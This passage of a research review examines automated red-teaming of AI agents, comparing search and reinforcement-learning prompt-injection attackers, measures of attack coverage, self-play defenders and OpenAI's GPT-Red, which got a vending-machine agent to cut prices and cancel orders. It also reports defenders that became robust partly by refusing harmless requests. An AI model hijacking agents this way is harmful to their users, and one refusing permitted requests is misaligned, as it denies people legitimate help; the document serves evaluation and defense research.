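Search methods need no initial training, so a fair comparison gives search and reinforcement learning the same number of queries to the target. Ma and colleagues did this with a prompted search, also called AutoDojo. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attacks, suggests why they succeeded or failed, and writes a new one. It repeats this six times for each attack goal and its place in the agent's data.

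They compared it with four earlier methods, including RL-Hammer and *PISmith*, against GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | AutoDojo | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 23.1% |
| DataFilter | 33.4% | 5.7% |
| PIGuard | 28.0% | 18.1% |
| Progent | 7.7% | 5.1% |

AutoDojo lost against one other defense and tied with *PISmith* against another. These results favor search, but the budget was far smaller than RL attackers normally use. If each new attack runs once on all the cases it could affect, six rounds over the benchmark's 389 cases take 2,334 runs. *PISmith*'s published settings for AgentDojo imply 44,800 runs. When Ma and colleagues trained each RL attacker with its published settings, both improved against nearly every defense, and *PISmith* improved substantially. AutoDojo still came first against eight defenses.

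The search had two other advantages. Its starting attacks included some from RL-Hammer, so it benefited from earlier training. It also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write attacks, while the trained attackers had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, so using the same number of target queries didn't equalize the computation.

Chen and colleagues got a different result when they gave AutoInject and evolutionary search the same small attack-writing model, comparison model and query budget. Against GPT-5-nano, AutoInject succeeded on 36.6% of banking tasks, compared with 13.9% for evolutionary search. On two easier open models, the methods performed about equally (42.5% versus 40.0%, and 35.0% for both). They had to write their own version of the evolutionary search because its developers had not released the code, so it may be weaker than the original.

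The two studies suggest that training helps a small model on a hard target, while a much stronger model can do better by searching without training. A developer with access to a strong model should probably try search before training. Neither study compares search and training using the same strong model.

AutoInject is closer to search than its use of reinforcement learning suggests, because it trains a new attacker for each combination of user task and attack goal. Each attacker has a budget of 260 queries to the target. Running it on all 949 combinations in AgentDojo could take 246,740 queries, plus a call to the comparison model for each attack. Reusing finished attacks takes far fewer queries, but they don't always work elsewhere.

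Small query budgets can also make a training method look weaker than it is. Chen and colleagues gave RL-Hammer 3,900 queries for 114 training tasks, or about 34 per task. RL-Hammer's published settings use 32 attempts per case and go through the cases 20 times. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a set of 310 training cases supplied with RL-Hammer's code. For that set, the published settings imply 198,400 attacks. A comparison at 3,900 queries therefore measures only what RL-Hammer can learn quickly.

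More queries help search too, though with diminishing returns. Against PIGuard, AutoDojo's success rate was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.

*Bayesian optimization* is designed for problems where only a limited number of queries is practical. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then tries inputs whose predicted scores are high or uncertain. Zheng and colleagues list it among the alternatives to reinforcement learning and warn that such methods depend heavily on good handwritten starting prompts. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues included it in their equal-budget comparisons, so it remains unclear how efficient it is compared with a trained attacker. It would face the same problem with rare successes, since a statistical model can learn little from a long list of zeros.

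### How early collapse can look efficient

An attacker that repeats one reliable attack tends to succeed immediately or not at all, so it looks good on any measure that ignores unsolved goals. Suppose two attackers get up to ten attempts at each of 100 goals and stop at the first success. One has settled on a single attack that always works on 60 of the goals and never works on the other 40. The other varies its attacks and has a 25% chance of success on every attempt.

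| | Collapsed attacker | Varied attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 60 | 94 |
| Average attempts on achieved goals | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Total attempts | 460 | 377 |
| Total attempts per achieved goal | 7.7 | 4.0 |

The collapsed attacker is about half as efficient when every attempt is counted, although it seems more than three times as efficient when only successes are counted. All 60 of its successes may come from a single weakness.

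*SIR* (2026) notes a similar bias in a comparison of two methods for attacking agents that operate a computer. The average number of attempts is calculated only over the tasks each method solves, which favors the weaker method because it mostly solves easy tasks. That method also runs many attempts on a separate language model before each query to the real target, so counting only target queries understates its total effort.

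Collapse can also make training seem to need few queries, because an attacker that settles on one strategy early may reach a high success rate quickly. Once its attacks on each goal either all succeed or all fail, the success rate levels off as if training were complete. Before stopping, the developer can try an earlier version of the attacker on the unsolved goals. If that version succeeds where the final one doesn't, training has stalled too soon.

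## Measuring coverage and reading the results

After a search, a developer has a set of successful attacks and wants to know how many of the target's failures they cover. Success rates measure how often attacks work and diversity scores measure how much they differ, but neither measures coverage directly. A more demanding test is to train a model on the attacks and check whether it resists new ones, though this test can also mislead.

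### Success per attack and per goal

"Attack success rate" can mean the share of attacks that succeed or the share of goals on which at least one attack succeeds. Suppose an attacker writes eight attacks for each of ten goals, and exactly one attack per goal succeeds. Its success rate is 12.5% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

A rate per goal also depends on the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which a method that varied a chatbot's text-generation settings succeeded on 89% of goals and GCG on 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each goal, while GCG's finished attack had one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

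Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment on two Llama 2 chatbots. Except at the highest temperatures, a single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time whatever the settings, but the share of goals achieved within 49 attempts rose with temperature. To see how this can happen, suppose each attempt has a 40% chance of achieving one goal and a 0% chance of achieving another. The average is 20%, and extra attempts can only achieve the first goal. If more randomness changes both chances to 20%, the average stays the same, but 49 attempts will almost certainly achieve both goals.

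Researchers sent each of 160 unmodified requests to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study reached 88% with about as many attempts, although with a different judge. A trained attacker that gets many attempts therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number.

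The choice of goals matters too. That earlier study listed ten requests as prohibited political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

### Four measures of variety

No success rate separates one weakness from twenty, so researchers usually report a measure of variety as well:

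| Measure | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | How many of each attack's word sequences also occur in the other attacks, averaged over all attacks | New wording for an old strategy |
| Mean embedding distance | 1 minus the cosine similarity of two attacks, averaged over all pairs | Text length, topic and the choice of embedding model |
| Diversity retention | The trained attacker's mean distance divided by the untrained attacker's | An untrained attacker that was already narrow |
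| Entropy over strategy labels | −Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of attacks with label *k* | A finer or coarser list of labels |

Self-BLEU usually counts sequences of one to four words. The score tends to rise with sample size because each attack has more texts to overlap with, so scores are comparable only between samples of the same size. It also doesn't reflect meaning, so a thorough paraphrase of an attack lowers the score as much as a new strategy would.

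Embedding distance reflects meaning better, but it also varies with text length. Before any training, pairs from the shortest third of Tava's attacks averaged 0.24 to 0.26 apart, and pairs from the longest third averaged 0.20 to 0.21. An attacker that only learned to write longer texts could therefore lose about a fifth of its measured diversity. Comparing texts of similar length corrects for this only partly. In two of Tava's three runs, at least 92% of the pairs from the later attackers fell into the longest group, which had no upper length limit.

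The embedding model also matters, because each model places texts at different distances. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker trained without entropy control wrote almost nothing but pretexts about novels, yet it ended with a mean distance of 0.30. Tava's attackers came from the same Qwen model and also wrote eight attacks per goal, but their mean distance before training was only 0.22 to 0.24. Taken at face value, these numbers would mean that the collapsed attacker was more varied than the untrained ones. Different instructions could also explain part of the gap, but either way the raw numbers are not comparable between studies.

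Diversity retention avoids that problem by comparing each attacker with its own starting point, measured with the same model on the same goals. But an attacker that began with one strategy and kept it could still get a perfect score of 1.

Strategy labels come closer to what a developer wants to know. Suppose an attacker uses three strategies for 90%, 5% and 5% of its attacks. The entropy of those shares is

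−0.9 log 0.9 − 2 × 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.39

and exp(0.39) is about 1.5. The attacker is therefore about as varied as one that divides its attacks equally among one and a half strategies. The figure is the same whether it writes three different texts or three million, because wording doesn't enter the calculation.

Mean embedding distance could rank this attacker below one that has a single strategy. Suppose attacks with the same strategy are 0.1 apart and attacks with different strategies are 0.5 apart. Two random attacks share a strategy 81.5% of the time, so the mean distance is 0.815 × 0.1 + 0.185 × 0.5 = 0.17. An attacker with one strategy would score higher if its settings varied enough to put its attacks 0.2 apart.

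Entropy over labels depends heavily on the list of labels used. If a more detailed list split the 90% strategy into nine equal parts, the effective number of strategies would jump from 1.5 to almost 11 without any change in the attacks. In Tava's experiment, a program gave each attack the label whose description had the closest embedding, so an attack that combined two techniques got only one label. Because the labels came from the same embedding model as the distances, the labels are not an independent check on the distances.

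### Why variety is not coverage

Coverage depends on which strategies the search has found, but all four measures describe what the attacker tends to write. If the attacker with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% writes 10,000 attacks, the collection will contain about 500 examples of each rare strategy, which is plenty for a developer who needs only one. Another attacker could use ten strategies equally often and miss a hundred others.

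Calculating coverage also requires knowing how many distinct failures exist. The car chatbot example listed all four weaknesses, but nobody has the full list for a real target.

A developer can measure coverage by planting a known set of weaknesses in the target, as Rosu and Wang planted hidden behaviors in their auditors' targets. An attacker that finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses has covered 60% of that set. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find, though, and a developer can plant only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

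Another option is to estimate the total number of failures by comparing two searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one search finds 20 distinct failures, another finds 15, and 10 appear in both, the standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. This assumes that the searches are independent and that all failures are equally easy to find. Two attackers that start from the same model and are trained on the same reward will probably settle on similar strategies, so their results will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

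### Explaining attacks from outside the search

He and colleagues used a third approach, comparing the collected attacks with attacks from another source. They ordered each attacker's successes by when they were discovered and, after every 25 training steps, built a dictionary of strategies from all successes so far. A language model then graded how fully the dictionary explained attacks from ChatInject, a separate method that disguises injected text as part of the conversation's own formatting. If a search keeps finding strategies that outside attacks also use, the score should keep rising.

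| Attacker | Score with Qwen, 4 billion parameters | Score with Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Levels off near 0.20 | Levels off near 0.35 |
| *PISmith* | Flat or falling after the second dictionary | Flat or falling after the second dictionary |
| PIPETTE | Reaches about 0.60 | Reaches about 0.77 |

The early plateau suggests that RL-Hammer and *PISmith* spent most of training collecting more examples of strategies they had already found. PIPETTE, which rewards successful attacks that its current dictionary explains poorly, kept improving for longer.

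These scores are grades converted to a scale from 0 to 1, not percentages of strategies covered. Under the grader's instructions, an attack gets a grade of 2 out of 5 if the dictionary accounts for 30% to just under 75% of its components, weighted by importance. That grade becomes a score of 0.25. If a critical component is missing, the grade drops to 1 and the score to 0.

The falling scores for *PISmith* also show a flaw in the measure. Adding attacks to a collection can't remove a strategy from it, so true coverage can't fall. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary, which has only 32 basic components, so part of the plateau could come from the dictionary rather than the search. ChatInject is also only one kind of attack, so a collection that explains it well could still miss many others.

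### More attacks, weaker defense

Training a model on the attacks gives more practical evidence, because nobody has to define a strategy. Zorz (2026) reported on He and colleagues' comparison of *PISmith* and RL-Hammer in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, on the news site Help Net Security. The agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, although it had more attacks to learn from.

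On the Qwen model, *PISmith* collected 7,132 successful attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but the strongest new attack succeeded in 19 of 40 test cases against the *PISmith*-trained agent and only 11 against the RL-Hammer-trained one. Zorz sensibly warns buyers that when a vendor says it tested against thousands of successful attacks, many of them may be the same attack.

The results support the conclusion that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to their value for training, but they don't show that the extra attacks did any harm. Although the agent trained on *PISmith*'s attacks did worse in three of the four comparisons, the gap was only one or two test cases in all but the first. On Llama, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671), so those comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of quantity. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen was the largest of all, with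 8,299 attacks, and it produced the most robust agents.

The 40 cases are also unusually hard to defend. He et al. chose them because simple attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen model, so 19 out of 40 is not an estimate of how often attackers would hijack the agent in general.

A defender can also become harder to hijack by getting worse at ordinary tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that rarely finishes anything has fewer chances to carry out an attacker's instructions, so this kind of test also has to measure how well the agent does ordinary tasks.

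### Self-play

Developers can train an attacker and a defender at the same time, instead of collecting attacks first and training the defender later. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method in which one Llama model with 8 billion parameters plays both roles. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests to make them harder to classify, and the defender answers them. The defender is rewarded for safe replies and for refusing only harmful requests, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

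A short argument from game theory motivates this design. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy. Write *r* for the defender's reward, with negative values for unsafe replies and zero for a plain refusal. If *A*\* and *D*\* are the equilibrium policies, then for any attack *x*,

*r*(*x*, *D*\*) ≥ *r*(*A*\*, *D*\*) ≥ *r*(*A*\*, refuse) = 0

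The first step holds because the attacker can't do better by switching to *x*, and the second because the defender can't do better by refusing everything. At equilibrium, no attack produces a reply that the judge labels unsafe. But this guarantee is only as reliable as the judge's labels, and real training may not reach an equilibrium. The main version of the trained defender still failed on 24% of the attacks in WildJailbreak.

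When the defender keeps learning, the attacker also stops being rewarded for repeating itself. Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, measured by embeddings, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender turned quite different requests into prompts about disinformation campaigns, and only about half of its rewrites preserved whether the original was harmful or harmless. However, self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so a learning defender is evidently not enough to prevent collapse. Tava's three attackers also produced a narrower range of attacks over time, although their target kept learning.

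The defenders are harder to interpret. This table gives their results on WildJailbreak, which contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious:

| Defender's training | Harmful attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks | 69.5% | 94.4% |
| Self-play | 53.6% | 91.8% |
| Fixed set, plus ordinary conversations | 43.2% | 89.4% |
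| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 24.0% | 80.6% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 6.2% | 47.0% |

Liu and colleagues report a headline improvement in robustness of 65.5%, which compares the fourth row with the first. The fourth defender also trained on ordinary conversations, so the figure combines the effects of self-play and the added data. Between rows that differ only in self-play, robustness improves by 23% without those conversations and 44% with them.

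Each drop in successful attacks comes with a drop in harmless requests answered, so some of the improvement is probably extra caution. In the last row, the defender trained on the least varied attacks was the hardest to break, but it answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. A defender's resistance therefore does not reliably measure how varied its training attacks were.

### A defender with a gap

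AdvGRPO, the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, keeps the attacker and defender in separate models and alternates between them every ten steps. The defender trains on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, earning reward for withholding the information sought by the harmful ones and for giving relevant, detailed answers to the rest. It therefore can't earn full reward by refusing everything.

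Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the resulting defender with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, which also trains two separate models but learns from comparisons between pairs of outputs. All the defenders started from the same Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
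| Original model | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

AdvGRPO reduced successful attacks by 93% on WildGuardTest and by 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but by only 39% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the defender did worse on DAN because the attacks it trained against weren't varied enough. They had already tried to keep it from adapting too closely to a narrow set of attacks by stopping training once the attacker's reward leveled off.

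That explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the table. AdvGame did much better on DAN, but it differs from AdvGRPO in its algorithm as well as in the attacks it found. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to train the same defender in the same way on attacks that differ only in variety. The attacker's strength also matters. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, AdvGRPO's defender did worse on all four sets, most clearly on WildJailbreak (31.7%).

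Self-RedTeam barely improved on the original model except on WildJailbreak, a much weaker result than its developers reported with Llama. These figures come from the paper on AdvGame, a rival method, and some methods may suit one family of models better than another. Even so, success with one defender is weak evidence that an attack method will work as well elsewhere.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-Red

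GPT-Red is the largest known use of this approach. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as some of its biggest post-training runs, which refine a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, GPT-Red learned through self-play against varied defenders. It earns reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. Each scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as success.

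In scenarios outside its training, the finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI also let it attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red caused three failures that anyone could recognize without a judge's opinion: it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

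OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Its main version, Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of such attacks, Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best product model from four months earlier. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

This is good evidence that the training worked against the attacks it used, but 0.05% is an average over attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. An average can also hide a type of attack that succeeds more often. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning. Their success rate on GPT-5.1 had reached 95% or more, and OpenAI says only that it is below 10% on Sol.

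GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so GPT-5.6's low failure rate against it shows resistance to an attacker the model had been trained to resist. An attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, and one with a different reward or starting model would be harder still. OpenAI writes that stronger defenders forced GPT-Red to find more diverse attacks, but its announcement includes no measure of diversity or coverage.

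### What follows from a result

A single confirmed failure proves that the target model can fail in that way, with no need for a success rate, diversity score or comparison. The finding remains useful even if the attacker that produced it had collapsed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

A success rate supports much less. If *f*(*x*) is the probability that the target fails on input *x*, a trained attacker's success rate is

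Σₓ π(*x*) *f*(*x*)

whereas the failure rate in ordinary use is

Σₓ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that a user writes *x*. Training changes π specifically to make the first sum large. In principle, a developer could correct for this by weighting each result by *p*(*x*)/π(*x*). But nobody knows *p* exactly, and a collapsed attacker almost never writes most of the inputs that users do, so there are no results to reweight.

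Comparing the measured failure rates of two targets is also risky, even with the same attacker and judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both targets fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes more false alarms on the first target and misses more failures on the second.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If half a million questions sampled independently from some source cause no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that source is below about 6 in a million. This calculation doesn't work for a trained attacker, because its half a million attacks may all test one strategy. The attacker may also be poorly suited to the target, as Slingshot was to GPT-5 Nano. Before treating an empty result as reassuring, a developer can check that the attacker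 finds planted weaknesses and that new runs from different starting points also find nothing.

### What to disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, check that their goals are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack method. For a trained attacker, readers need some further details:

- what the attacker could see and change, which targets it trained against, and whether the tested model had already learned from its attacks;
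- success per attack and per goal, with the number of attempts, the target's settings and the result of an untrained attacker given the same number of attempts;
- how many late successes people read, and how many of those they confirmed;
- all queries used in training, including those from abandoned runs;
- variety among successful attacks at several points in training, with the sample size, text lengths and embedding model;
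- the number of attacks in each strategy, the list of strategies, and who or what assigned the labels;
- results for each random seed, including runs that collapsed, and the goals that no attack achieved;
- for any defense trained on the attacks, its results on attacks from other sources and on harmless requests.

Publishing the attacks would let others count the strategies for themselves, but it would also help people misuse them. A developer can instead give outside testers private access to a random sample of the successful attacks. The sample has to be random because hand-picked examples usually look more varied than the collection they come from.
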